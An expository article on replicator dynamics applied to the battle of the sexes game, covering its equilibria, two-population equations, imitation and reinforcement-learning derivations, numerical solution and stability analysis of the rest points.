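# Replicator dynamics in the battle of the sexes

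## The game, its three equilibria and the idea of a replicator equation

The battle of the sexes is a two-player game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Replicator dynamics are differential equations that describe how behaviour changes in a large population when strategies with above-average payoffs spread and those with below-average payoffs decline. Game theorists apply the equations to the game to study how two groups with opposed preferences can settle on a convention, in which everyone in both groups makes the same choice, and which group's preference it favours. The game dates from 1957 and the equations from 1978.

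### The story and the payoffs

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced the game in their book *Games and Decisions*. A man and a woman must each choose between a prize fight and a ballet for the evening, without knowing the other's choice. He prefers the fight and she prefers the ballet, but both care more about going out together than about seeing the show they like. Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025) compare them to a couple who have forgotten where they agreed to meet, in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game*. In Luce and Raiffa's version, if both attend the same event, the person who prefers it gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. If they end up apart, each gets −1.

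Later authors changed the outings, often so that the players need not be a man and a woman. One well-known version uses concerts of Bach and Stravinsky. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) uses the opera and the movies. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column player: Opera | Column player: Movies |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: Opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
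| **Row player: Movies** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This table is a convenient running example because it has the same solutions as Luce and Raiffa's. Each payoff is 1 higher than in their table, and adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change how the choices compare.

The zeros simplify the story by making an evening alone at the opera worth no more to an opera lover than an evening alone at a film. Luzzati and colleagues object that the −1s in Luce and Raiffa's version have the same effect, although the man in it is supposed to like the fight for its own sake. To fix this, they build each payoff from two parts, for example 5 for company and 4 for seeing one's favourite event. Going together then gives one player 9 and the other 5, while going alone gives 4 at one's favourite event and 0 at the other. The couple still has the same two ways to coordinate. The game is a battle of the sexes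 only if both players value company more than seeing their favourite event. If company is worth only 3, there is no coordination problem, because each does better at the favourite event whatever the other does, and they spend the evening apart.

### Three equilibria

A pure strategy in this game is a choice of Opera or Movies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each, and the payoff is then an expected value. A best reply is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against the opponent's strategy. When each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player gains by deviating alone. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call the equilibrium strict if each strategy is the only best reply to the other, so that a player who deviates alone lowers their own payoff.

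Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria. At (Opera, Opera), switching alone would reduce the row player's payoff from 3 to 0 and the column player's from 2 to 0. At (Movies, Movies), the row player would lose 2 and the column player 3. These losses are the payoff gaps, denoted a1 = 3 and b1 = 2 at (Opera, Opera) and a2 = 2 and b2 = 3 at (Movies, Movies), where a is the row player's gap and b the column player's.

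The third equilibrium is mixed. Let x be the probability that the row player chooses Opera, and y the probability that the column player does. The row player then expects 3y from Opera and 2(1 − y) from Movies. Nobody has a reason to keep mixing two options if one of them pays more, so in a mixed equilibrium the two must pay the same:

3y = 2(1 − y), which gives y = 2/5.

The column player expects 2x from Opera and 3(1 − x) from Movies, and is indifferent when x = 3/5. In terms of the gaps, the mixed equilibrium lies at x* = b2/(b1 + b2) and y* = a2/(a1 + a2). Oddly, each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. The row player chooses Opera three times in five because that frequency leaves the column player indifferent.

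There are no other equilibria. If y is above 2/5, the row player's only best reply is Opera, and the column player's only best reply to that is also Opera. If y is below 2/5, the same reasoning leads to Movies. If y is exactly 2/5, the column player is mixing, which requires x = 3/5. Biologists use the same name for a different game, Richard Dawkins's model of males and females. *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (2007) describes this game, which has no pure equilibrium and in which behaviour cycles.

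The mixed equilibrium treats the players equally but is bad for both. They meet at the opera with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and at the movies with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, so they match 48% of the time. In 36% of evenings each goes alone to the event they prefer, and in the remaining 16% each goes alone to the other's favourite. The row player's expected payoff is 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2, and the column player's is the same. This is less than the 2 a player would get by always going along with the other's choice.

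Luzzati and colleagues give each player 5 for company and 4 for being at their favourite, and with these payoffs the players coordinate even less often. The gaps become 9 and 1, so by the formulas each player chooses their own favourite 90% of the time, and the two match on only 18% of evenings.

Luce and Raiffa already knew of a fair and efficient solution. If the couple can talk beforehand, they can agree to toss a coin and both go to the event it selects. With the Opera–Movies payoffs, each then expects 2.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. Robert Aumann generalized this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. This solution requires a signal that both players can see and an understanding that both will follow it, and the basic game has neither.

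### Why the equilibria do not settle the matter

In the MathWorld entry *Battle of the Sexes*, Weisstein gives the Opera–Movies payoffs and says the game illustrates selection among equilibria rather than a conflict over whether to cooperate. All three equilibria satisfy Nash's definition, so the definition alone does not select one.

John Nash gave two justifications for his equilibrium concept in his doctoral thesis of 1950. One concerns rational players who know the whole game and play it once. The economist Eric van Damme explained the argument at a Nobel seminar whose proceedings are Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues' *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). If there is a single correct prediction of what rational players will do, each player can work it out, and no one can have a reason to depart from it once they know it, so it must be an equilibrium. The argument depends on the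 prediction being unique. The battle of the sexes has three equilibria, so a player may be certain that the other is rational and still not know whether to go to the opera.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a principle for choosing between equilibria, called risk dominance. In two-by-two games like this one, it selects the equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses from deviating is larger. In the running example the products are 3 × 2 at Opera and 2 × 3 at Movies, so they tie and the principle selects neither. Talking doesn't obviously help either. Luce and Raiffa observed that if the man announces he is going to the fight, and the woman believes him, her best reply is to go too. But she could make the same kind of announcement about the ballet, and the players would then dispute who gets to speak first. Luce and Raiffa also thought an arrogant announcement might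 cause enough resentment to change the payoffs.

Nash's other justification, which he called the mass-action interpretation, does not rely on rational deduction. Jörgen Weibull set it out at the same seminar. Each time the game is played, one row player and one column player are drawn at random from two separate populations. The players need not understand the game and only learn from experience how well each option has done. A mixed strategy can then describe a population in which nobody randomises. For example, x = 3/5 can mean that 60% of row players always go to the opera and the other 40% never do. The passage remained unpublished in Nash's thesis, and Hofbauer and Sigmund note that others rediscovered the idea many years later as the evolutionary approach to games.

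The mass-action argument alone describes only a settled population. If people have learned which strategies give the highest payoff and behaviour has stopped changing, everyone is using one of those strategies, so the population is at an equilibrium, but it could be any of the three. Determining which one occurs requires a starting point and a rule for how the shares change, as well as the game's payoffs.

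Some early users of these models hoped for more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts how theorists at first expected evolutionary ideas to solve the selection problem, but then had to choose among rival definitions of evolutionary stability, each with some merit. Some of the dynamic models even preserved strategies that are worse than an alternative whatever the opponent does. A prediction of this kind is therefore only as good as the adjustment rule behind it, so it is worth examining where that rule comes from.

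### The replicator equation

The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the standard rule for a single population from simple bookkeeping. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals who use strategy i, and N the size of the whole population. Offspring use their parent's strategy. The payoff fᵢ is the rate at which users of strategy i multiply, so nᵢ grows at rate fᵢ. The population as a whole grows at the average rate φ, which is the sum of all the fᵢ, each weighted by its strategy's share. The share sᵢ = nᵢ/N is a ratio, and a ratio grows at the difference between the growth rates of its top and its bottom. This gives

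dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ (fᵢ − φ).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to its current size and to the amount by which the strategy's payoff exceeds the population average. The share shrinks if the strategy earns less than average.

The formula does not require actual births. Taylor and Jonker also allowed for individuals who switch to strategies that are doing well, which is the natural reading for people choosing between operas and films. They allowed two readings of the shares as well, and the mathematics is the same for both. The shares can be the proportions of types, if each individual sticks to one strategy, or how often the population as a whole uses each option, if individuals randomise. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund introduced the name "replicator equation" in 1983, but as Hofbauer and Sigmund point out, the equation had already appeared in population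 genetics and in work on chemical networks.

With only two strategies one share is enough, since the other is whatever remains. Call it s. The average payoff is then s f₁ + (1 − s) f₂, and substituting this into the equation leaves

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(f₁ − f₂).

For example, suppose the members of one population meet in random pairs and have the same preferences. Each gets 3 if both choose the first option, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. If a share s of the population chooses the first option, the average payoffs are f₁ = 3s and f₂ = 2(1 − s), so ds/dt = s(1 − s)(5s − 2). Starting from s = 0.5, the first option's share rises at an initial rate of 0.125 per unit of time. Starting from s = 0.3, it falls at an initial rate of 0.105. At s = 0.4 the payoffs are equal and the shares stay constant, but a population that starts above that level moves towards everyone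 choosing the first option, and one that starts below it moves towards everyone choosing the second.

The factor s(1 − s) makes change slow when s is near 0 or 1. At s = 0.99 the first option earns far more than the second, but its share grows at a rate of only about 0.03 because few players are left to switch. Near s = 0, a rare strategy grows slowly because it has few users to copy.

The equation is this simple because it makes some strong assumptions. Shares can change smoothly only if the population is infinitely large, though Hofbauer and Sigmund note that one can instead read them as averages over many populations. Individuals meet at random, so a strategy's payoff depends only on the overall shares, and neighbours have no special effect. No new strategies appear. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) still describes the classical equation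 as a deterministic process in infinitely large populations without mutation.

The replicator equation does not introduce new strategies. If a strategy's share s is exactly 0, then ds/dt = 0, however high its payoff would be. Weibull classed the equation as imitative because people can copy only what someone is already doing. A population can therefore be at a rest point, where the equation gives no change, without being at a Nash equilibrium.

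The assumption that time is continuous also matters. Taylor and Jonker studied a discrete version as well, in which the population changes one generation at a time. They gave a three-strategy game in which a rest point attracts nearby populations under the continuous equation but not under the discrete one, because the discrete steps overshoot.

The single-population equation also assumes a symmetric game. Tuyls and colleagues define this as one in which both players have the same strategies and the row player's payoff table A is the transpose of the column player's table B, so swapping seats changes nothing. The Opera–Movies game, with its strategies labelled as they are, fails the second condition. When both players choose Opera, the row player gets 3 and the column player gets 2. Because payoffs depend on the seat as well as on the choices, the game needs two shares, x for the row players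 and y for the column players. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives a pair of coupled equations for how they change.

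## Writing the equations for two populations

Every encounter now pairs a row player from population 1 with a column player from population 2, whose payoff tables are A and B as before. If xᵢ is the share of population 1 that uses option i, and yⱼ the share of population 2 that uses option j, the equations in the notation of Tuyls and colleagues are

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy].

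Here (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of option i to a row player who meets column players at random, and xᵀAy is the average payoff across all row players. The equation for y has the same structure. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) reduces these equations to two assumptions. As with one population, an unused option stays unused, and the difference between the growth rates of any two options in the same population equals the difference between their average payoffs.

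### From payoff tables to payoff gaps

With two options each, x and y alone describe the state. Write A₁₂ for the row player's payoff when the row player chooses the first option and the column player the second, and likewise for the other entries. The row player's two options then earn

f₁ = A₁₁y + A₁₂(1 − y)

f₂ = A₂₁y + A₂₂(1 − y).

As in the single-population case, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂). Subtracting the two payoffs and collecting terms gives

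f₁ − f₂ = (A₁₁ − A₂₁)y − (A₂₂ − A₁₂)(1 − y).

The two brackets are the row player's payoff gaps, a1 and a2, so the difference is a1·y − a2(1 − y), or (a1 + a2)y − a2. The same steps for the column player, with b1 = B₁₁ − B₁₂ and b2 = B₂₂ − B₂₁, complete the pair:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)((a1 + a2)y − a2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)((b1 + b2)x − b2).

In the running example the gaps are a1 = 3, a2 = 2, b1 = 2 and b2 = 3, so

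dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 3).

Suppose half of each population goes to the opera. Row players earn 1.5 on average from Opera and 1 from Movies, so x rises at a rate of 0.125. Column players earn 1 from Opera and 1.5 from Movies, so y falls at the same rate. Each population moves towards its own favourite. If 70% of row players go to the opera instead of half, Opera also becomes the better choice for column players, and both shares rise.

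Whether x rises or falls depends only on y, because row players never play against each other. The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both options are in use, so it affects only how fast x changes. In the single-population game, each new opera-goer made the opera more attractive to the rest of the group. Here, a new opera-goer in population 1 makes the opera more attractive only to population 2, and this affects population 1 only later, once column players have responded.

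The dependence is even simpler in terms of odds. The odds of Opera among row players, x/(1 − x), grow at the rate (a1 + a2)y − a2, which does not depend on x. When half the column players choose Opera, those odds grow at a rate of 50% per unit of time, whether 1% or 99% of row players currently choose it. Hofbauer uses the logarithms of such ratios to rewrite the equations as du/dt = f(v), dv/dt = g(u), where each variable's rate of change depends only on the other variable.

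### A table whose mismatches are not zero

In the running example, every mismatch has a payoff of zero, so the gaps equal the payoffs and the two are easy to confuse. *Non-Payoff Monotonic Dynamics in an Evolutionary Game of Courtship* (Chacoma, Kuperman and Zanette, 2015) studies a battle of the sexes in which they differ. A man and a woman each take either a direct or an indirect approach to courtship. Both do better if their approaches match, but the man prefers that both be direct and the woman that both be indirect.

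| | Woman: direct | Woman: indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Man: direct** | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Man: indirect** | −2, −2 | 1, 2 |

Let x be the share of men who are direct and y the share of women. If both are direct, a man who switches alone goes from 2 to −2, so a1 = 4. If both are indirect, he goes from 1 to −1, so a2 = 2. For the woman the corresponding losses are b1 = 1 − (−1) = 2 and b2 = 2 − (−2) = 4. The equations are

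dx/dt = x(1 − x)(6y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(6x − 4),

which match those of Chacoma and colleagues once a factor of 2 comes out of each bracket. The mixed equilibrium is at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3.

Using the matching payoffs 2 and 1 in place of the gaps 4 and 2 would still give the right mixed equilibrium here, because the two pairs happen to have the same ratio, but it would halve the speed. In the example of Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa, the matching payoffs are 9 and 5 but the gaps are 9 and 1, so the same mistake would put each side's favourite at 64% in the mixed equilibrium instead of 90%.

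Differences in notation can cause a similar mistake. Hofbauer indexes the column player's payoffs with that player's own choice first, so his table is the transpose of Tuyls and colleagues' B. Confusing the two makes no difference in the running example, but in the courtship game it swaps the woman's mismatch payoffs and turns 6x − 4 into 6x − 3.

### Which changes of payoff matter

The equations depend only on the differences between payoffs, so any change that preserves those differences leaves the equations the same. Hofbauer and Sigmund state this rule for one population, where adding a constant to every entry in a column of A has no effect on the replicator equation. This is because if every row player receives a bonus whenever the partner chooses Opera, no row player can earn it by switching strategies.

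In the courtship table, we can add 2 to the man's payoffs against a direct woman and 1 to his payoffs against an indirect one. We can also add 1 to the woman's payoffs against a direct man and 2 to hers against an indirect one. Every mismatch then pays both players 0, and the matching outcomes pay (4, 2) and (2, 4). Nobody can lose anything in this new game, but the populations follow exactly the same paths at the same speeds as before.

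A bonus for a player's own choice does change the equation. If row players get an extra 1 for going to the opera, whether or not their partner goes too, a1 rises from 3 to 4 and a2 falls from 2 to 1. The bracket in the running example becomes 5y − 1, so row players move towards Opera when more than 20% of column players go there, instead of more than 40%.

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number leaves the mixed equilibrium in place but can change the paths the populations follow. Doubling the row player's payoffs, for example, doubles both gaps, so x changes in the same direction as before at every state but twice as fast, while y keeps its old speed. The relative speed r = (b1 + b2)/(a1 + a2) falls from 1 to 1/2, which can change the convention that a given starting point leads to. Doubling both players' payoffs keeps the paths the same and makes the populations move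 along them twice as fast.

Standard game theory treats payoffs as utilities. One person's utility scale has no fixed relation to another's, and rescaling it makes no substantive difference. But the replicator equations treat a payoff as a growth rate, so its scale must be justified by how people actually change their behavior.

### Imitation in proportion to the gain

Karl Schlag's *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1994) gives one such account, using two populations of equal size. In each round, every member plays one randomly chosen member of the other population, then sees what one member of their own population did and earned. Players know the range of their possible payoffs, but not the game or what anyone else is likely to do. Under the proportional imitation rule, a player copies the person they observed only if that person earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference.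 The constant of proportionality, σ, can be at most 1 divided by the width of the payoff range, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

Payoffs in the running example range from 0 to 3, so we can set σ = 1/3. We again start with half of each population choosing Opera. A row player who chose Opera got 3 or 0 with equal chance, and one who chose Movies got 0 or 2. When a Movies player observes an Opera player, the Opera player has the higher payoff in two of the four equally likely pairs of payoffs, by 3 and by 1, so the chance of switching is (1/3) × (3 + 1)/4 = 1/3. When an Opera player observes a Movies player, the Movies player has the higher payoff in only one of the four pairs, by 2, so the chance of switching is 1/6. A quarter of the row players make each of these observations. The share choosing Opera therefore rises by (1/4)(1/3 − 1/6) = 1/24 in the round, which is σ times the 0.125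 from the replicator equation.

The agreement holds for any payoffs. The expected amount by which Opera's payoff exceeds Movies', minus the expected amount by which Movies' exceeds Opera's, equals the difference between their average payoffs, f₁ − f₂, so the net flow into Opera is σx(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂). If the rule responded to the size of the gain in any other way, the two expected amounts would not reduce to the difference in average payoffs.

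A natural alternative is "imitate if better", where a player always copies anyone who earned more. Schlag shows that this rule can lower average payoffs, and it does so in the running example. Suppose a row player who chose Opera compares payoffs with one who chose Movies. The Opera player earned more if their partner also chose Opera, which happens with probability y. The Movies player earned more if both players' partners chose Movies, which happens with probability (1 − y)². These probabilities are equal at y ≈ 0.382, slightly below the 0.4 at which the two options pay the same on average. With 39% of column players at the opera, Opera pays row players 1.17 on average and Movies pays 1.22, but Opera still spreads because the rule depends on how often an option earns more, not on how much more it earns.

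Schlag favors proportional imitation because it never lowers a player's expected payoff from one round to the next, in any game whose payoffs fall within the known range, and raises it by more than other rules with that guarantee. Players using one variant do equally well without knowing what the other person earned. They reconsider with a probability proportional to how far their own payoff fell short of the maximum, then copy whoever they happen to observe. The guarantee assumes that nobody else changes strategy, though. The link to the replicator equations is also limited to the short run, in that a large enough population very probably stays close to the path of a discrete version of the equations over a fixed number of rounds.

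Other forms of imitation lead to other equations. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) examines the Fermi rule, in which the chance of copying is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference and some noise remains. This rule does not produce the replicator equation, even in an infinite population. Hofbauer and Sigmund call a process payoff monotonic if options with higher average payoffs always have higher growth rates. Strict equilibria attract nearby states under all such processes, so the choice among them has a limited effect on the battle of the sexes, though the paths between the equilibria can differ.

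In Schlag's model, the effective speed of each population is σ times its payoffs, and the best σ is smaller when the range of possible payoffs is wider. If the row player's payoffs double and the range doubles with them, row players respond half as strongly to each unit of payoff, so the speed doesn't change. On this reading, r compares how readily the two populations act on the payoff differences they see.

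### One player who learns by reinforcement

The equations also describe a single pair of players who learn from their own experience. In this reading, x is the probability that the row player chooses Opera, and no population is needed. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, started from the stochastic learning theory of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) set out the argument in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, using a simple learning rule that Cross proposed in 1973.

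Rescale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let α be a small step size. If the player chooses Opera and gets a reward r, then x rises by αr(1 − x). If the player chooses Movies and gets r, then x falls by αrx. The player does the first with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, so the expected change is

x · αE₁(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αE₂x = αx(1 − x)(E₁ − E₂),

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected rewards from the two options. This is the replicator equation again, with α setting the pace. At x = y = 0.5 in the running example, after dividing payoffs by 3, the rewards are 1/2 and 1/3 and the expected change is α/24.

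The step size α must be small. With α = 1, a single successful evening at the opera would raise x from 0.5 to 1, and the row player would never try the movies again. With α = 0.001, the same evening raises x only to 0.5005, so chance outcomes can average out over many evenings. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated learners with this smaller step size in three other two-player games and found that the learners followed the replicator paths precisely.

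In Börgers and Sarin's working paper, the limit holds only under certain conditions. When these fail, a second effect, probability matching, operates alongside the replicator process. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* shows that players in the Cross model need not end up at a strict equilibrium. In the courtship table, for example, adding 2 to each payoff and dividing by 4 brings the payoffs between 0 and 1. A direct man and an indirect woman who meet then each get 0.25. Every positive reward strengthens whatever the player just did, so with any fixed step size a couple can, by bad luck, reinforce this mismatch until neither tries anything else. Adding a constant to the payoffs can therefore matter a good deal to actual learners, even though it doesn't change the limiting equations.

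Researchers in multi-agent learning, where several programs learn by interacting, use the equations because of this second derivation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the derivation lets them study training with standard tools for differential equations, such as rest points and basins of attraction.

### When success does not breed copying

Both derivations make the better-paying option gain ground. Chacoma and colleagues also tried a rule for the courtship game that does not. They assumed that people gain self-esteem as their total payoff accumulates, and that the more self-esteem they have, the more they insist on their own favourite approach. A successful man becomes more direct and a successful woman more indirect. With an S-shaped curve linking total payoff to behaviour, the equations are

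dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)P

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)Q,

where P = 1 − 2x − 3y + 6xy is the average payoff of the men and Q = 2 − 3x − 4y + 6xy that of the women. Neither equation compares the two options. Men become more direct whenever their average payoff is positive, even if being indirect would pay them better.

Both conventions now become unstable, because doing well leads the people who had settled for their second choice to abandon it. If everyone is direct except a few women, the women earn about 1 each, so their self-esteem grows and they become less direct, even though they then lose their match. If nearly everyone is indirect, the men earn about 1, gain confidence and drift towards being direct.

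In simulations with 2,000 individuals whose starting strategies were close together, the population ended in one of three states, depending on where it began. In the first, all the men were indirect and all the women direct, so everybody used their less preferred approach and earned −2. Because they kept failing, their self-esteem stayed too low for them to try anything else. In the second, the men were all direct and the women were direct half the time. In the third, the women were all indirect and the men were split evenly between the two approaches.

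The self-esteem rule depends on raw payoffs, so it gives different results for the two courtship tables even though they are equivalent under the replicator equations. With the adjusted table, where matches give payoffs of (4, 2) and (2, 4) and mismatches give 0, nobody's self-esteem can ever fall. If both populations use both approaches, men become steadily more direct and women steadily more indirect until they never match.

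Chacoma and colleagues also let men copy one another. At each encounter, a man had some probability of using a randomly chosen man's strategy instead of his own. Above a probability of about 0.87, all the men converged on a single approach, but the women did not coordinate on it. When strategies were evenly spread at the start, the men were equally likely to converge on either approach. They copied without regard to how well the other man was doing. This kind of copying produces uniformity, but strict equilibria become attractive only when individuals copy successful strategies.

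Chacoma and colleagues assumed the psychology in their model. They cite experiments linking success to self-esteem, but they chose the curve themselves and did not fit the model to courtship data. The model is still a useful counterexample because its rule is not obviously absurd.

### Solving the equations on a computer

Few people draw these paths by hand, and Hofbauer warns against using standard numerical solvers for them. The two-population equations have a conserved structure. In the running example the quantity

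2 ln y + 3 ln(1 − y) − 3 ln x − 2 ln(1 − x)

stays the same along each path, much as energy does in a frictionless mechanical system. A general-purpose solver makes a small error at every step, and nothing prevents the errors from building up and changing this quantity.

Numerical error does the most damage in Dawkins's game, where the true paths are closed loops. Euler's method, the simplest solver, moves in a straight line along the current direction at each step, so it lands slightly outside the loop each time and produces a false outward spiral. In the battle of the sexes, most paths run to one convention or the other, so a small error does little harm unless the path starts close to the boundary between the two, where the error can send it to the wrong convention.

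Hofbauer's remedy is to update the populations in turn. The method first adds a constant C to every payoff, large enough to make them all positive. It then multiplies the share of row players using each option by that option's payoff divided by the row players' average payoff. Finally, it does the same for the column players, using the row players' new shares. A larger C makes the steps smaller. Physicists have long used similar alternating updates to compute the motion of mechanical systems. Hofbauer shows that his method preserves area in the logarithmic coordinates, as the exact equations do.

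A simulation with large time steps is also a different model from the equations. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three discrete processes that all approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink. They tested the processes on a single population choosing between two options that become less attractive as more people use them. A biological model of reproduction converged at any step size, but proportional imitation could become unstable or chaotic when the steps were large. That game rewards people for choosing differently from others, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the battle of the sexes.

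Alternating updates also give a slight advantage to whichever population goes first. In the running example, a start with half of each population at the opera lies on the boundary between the conventions. If C = 10 and the row players update first, then after one round x is 0.5111 and y is 0.4901, which add up to slightly more than 1. Simultaneous updating would have kept the sum at exactly 1 and the populations on the boundary. With alternating updates, the column players respond to row players who have already moved towards Opera, and the populations eventually settle on Opera. If the column players go first, the same start leads to Movies.

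## Finding the rest points and testing their stability

A short calculation by hand finds every state at which the two populations can remain unchanged, and what happens after a small disturbance at each one. A simulation follows only one starting point at a time.

### Five rest points, three equilibria

At a rest point both rates of change are zero. In the running example the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 2)

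dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 3).

The first is zero if x = 0, x = 1 or y = 2/5. The second is zero if y = 0, y = 1 or x = 3/5. If y = 2/5, the second is zero only if x = 3/5, which gives the mixed equilibrium. Otherwise x is 0 or 1, and then y must be 0 or 1 as well. So there are five rest points: the mixed equilibrium and the four corners of the square of possible states.

There are no rest points on the edges of the square between the corners. On an edge, everyone in one population plays the same strategy, so the other population's two strategies differ in payoff by a fixed amount, and the share playing the better one keeps growing toward 100%.

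Only two of the four corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are Nash equilibria. At (1, 0) everyone goes to their own favourite and earns 0, though either player could gain 2 by joining the other. At (0, 1) everyone goes to the other side's favourite, and a player who switched alone would gain 3. Both states are rest points of the replicator equations only because people learn by copying, and nobody there is using the better option.

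Setting the equations to zero gives five rest points, but not all of them are Nash equilibria. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain how the two are related in what they call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. A rest point must be a Nash equilibrium if it is stable, meaning that populations that start close to it remain close, or if some path along which both populations use both options approaches it in the long run. The mismatched corners meet neither condition.

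### How a Jacobian works

Suppose a disturbance moves the populations slightly away from a rest point, by p in x and by q in y. Over such a small distance the equations are almost linear:

dp/dt = J₁₁p + J₁₂q

dq/dt = J₂₁p + J₂₂q.

The four coefficients form the Jacobian matrix. Each is a partial derivative. J₁₂, for example, is the amount by which dx/dt changes per unit of y when x stays fixed. Differentiating the general equations gives

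J₁₁ = (1 − 2x)((a1 + a2)y − a2)

J₁₂ = (a1 + a2)x(1 − x)

J₂₁ = (b1 + b2)y(1 − y)

J₂₂ = (1 − 2y)((b1 + b2)x − b2).

A disturbance usually changes direction as it develops, but in certain directions, called eigenvectors, it only grows or shrinks, at a rate proportional to its size. The constant of proportionality is the eigenvalue, λ, so after time t the disturbance is e^(λt) times its original size. A system with two variables has two eigenvalues. If both are negative, every small disturbance dies away and the rest point is asymptotically stable. If either is positive, some disturbances grow.

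Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the state circles the rest point and the real part determines whether the circles widen or narrow. If the real part is zero, the linear approximation can't determine whether the rest point is stable, because stability may depend on the small terms it leaves out.

### The corners

At a corner, x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are both zero, so J₁₂ and J₂₁ are zero and the eigenvalues are J₁₁ and J₂₂. At (1, 1), where everyone goes to the opera, J₁₁ = (1 − 2)(5 − 2) = −3 and J₂₂ = (1 − 2)(5 − 3) = −2. The eigenvalues at the other corners can be calculated the same way.

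| State (x, y) | Behaviour | Nash equilibrium? | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Everyone at the opera | Yes, strict | −3, −2 | Asymptotically stable |
| (0, 0) | Everyone at the movies | Yes, strict | −2, −3 | Asymptotically stable |
| (1, 0) | Everyone at their own favourite | No | 2, 2 | Repels in every direction |
| (0, 1) | Everyone at the other side's favourite | No | 3, 3 | Repels in every direction |
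| (3/5, 2/5) | Both options in use on each side | Yes, mixed | 1.2, −1.2 | Saddle |

Each eigenvalue at a corner equals the amount a player would gain by switching strategies alone. The eigenvalues are −a1 and −b1 at (1, 1), −a2 and −b2 at (0, 0), a2 and b1 at (1, 0), and a1 and b2 at (0, 1). At a strict equilibrium, a player who switches alone loses, so both eigenvalues are negative and the point is asymptotically stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the converse also holds with two populations, so a rest point is asymptotically stable only if it is a strict equilibrium.

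The signs of the eigenvalues determine whether a rest point is stable, and their sizes determine how fast the populations approach or leave it. Suppose everyone goes to the opera except 1% of each population. After one unit of time, the share still going to the movies is about 0.05% among row players and 0.14% among column players. The row players switch faster because they prefer the opera and so lose more by going to the movies alone.

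The conventions can recover from more than tiny disturbances. If x is above 3/5 and y is above 2/5, both brackets in the equations are positive, so both shares keep rising until everyone goes to the opera. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, prove stability using relative entropy, a measure of distance from information theory. For the opera convention, this is −ln x − ln y, which is zero at (1, 1) and positive everywhere else. At x = y = 0.7, it equals 0.71 and is falling by 0.6 per unit of time.

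The more people value company, the more strongly a mismatched corner repels. In the example of Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa, where the payoff gaps are 9 and 1, both eigenvalues are 9 at the corner where everyone goes to the other side's favourite and 1 at the corner where everyone goes to their own. If company is worth 3 instead of 5, both eigenvalues at the second corner become −1, and that corner attracts.

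### The mixed equilibrium

At (3/5, 2/5) the brackets in J₁₁ and J₂₂ are zero, so the other two coefficients do all the work. Both equal 5 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 1.2, which leaves

dp/dt = 1.2q

dq/dt = 1.2p.

Adding the equations shows that p + q grows at a rate of 1.2 times its size, and subtracting them shows that p − q shrinks at the same rate. The eigenvalues are therefore 1.2 and −1.2, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle.

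Suppose a disturbance takes the populations to x = 0.61 and y = 0.41, so that both play Opera slightly more than in equilibrium. Each population's extra use of Opera raises the payoff to Opera in the other, so both play it still more, and the disturbance doubles about every 0.58 units of time. At x = 0.61 and y = 0.39, each population plays its own favourite slightly more than in equilibrium. Each favourite then gives a lower payoff because the other population chooses it less often, so both populations move back towards equilibrium. Most disturbances combine the two patterns. The shrinking part soon becomes negligible, and the growing part moves the populations away from equilibrium.

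The same calculation with general payoffs gives

λ² = x\*(1 − x\*) y\*(1 − y\*) (a1 + a2)(b1 + b2).

If we substitute x\* = b2/(b1 + b2) and y\* = a2/(a1 + a2), this becomes

λ² = a1·a2·b1·b2 / ((a1 + a2)(b1 + b2)),

which is the form that Dubey and colleagues use. The running example gives 36/25, the square of 1.2. The courtship game of Chacoma, Kuperman and Zanette has gaps of 4 and 2 for the man and 2 and 4 for the woman, so λ² = 64/36 and the eigenvalues are 4/3 and −4/3.

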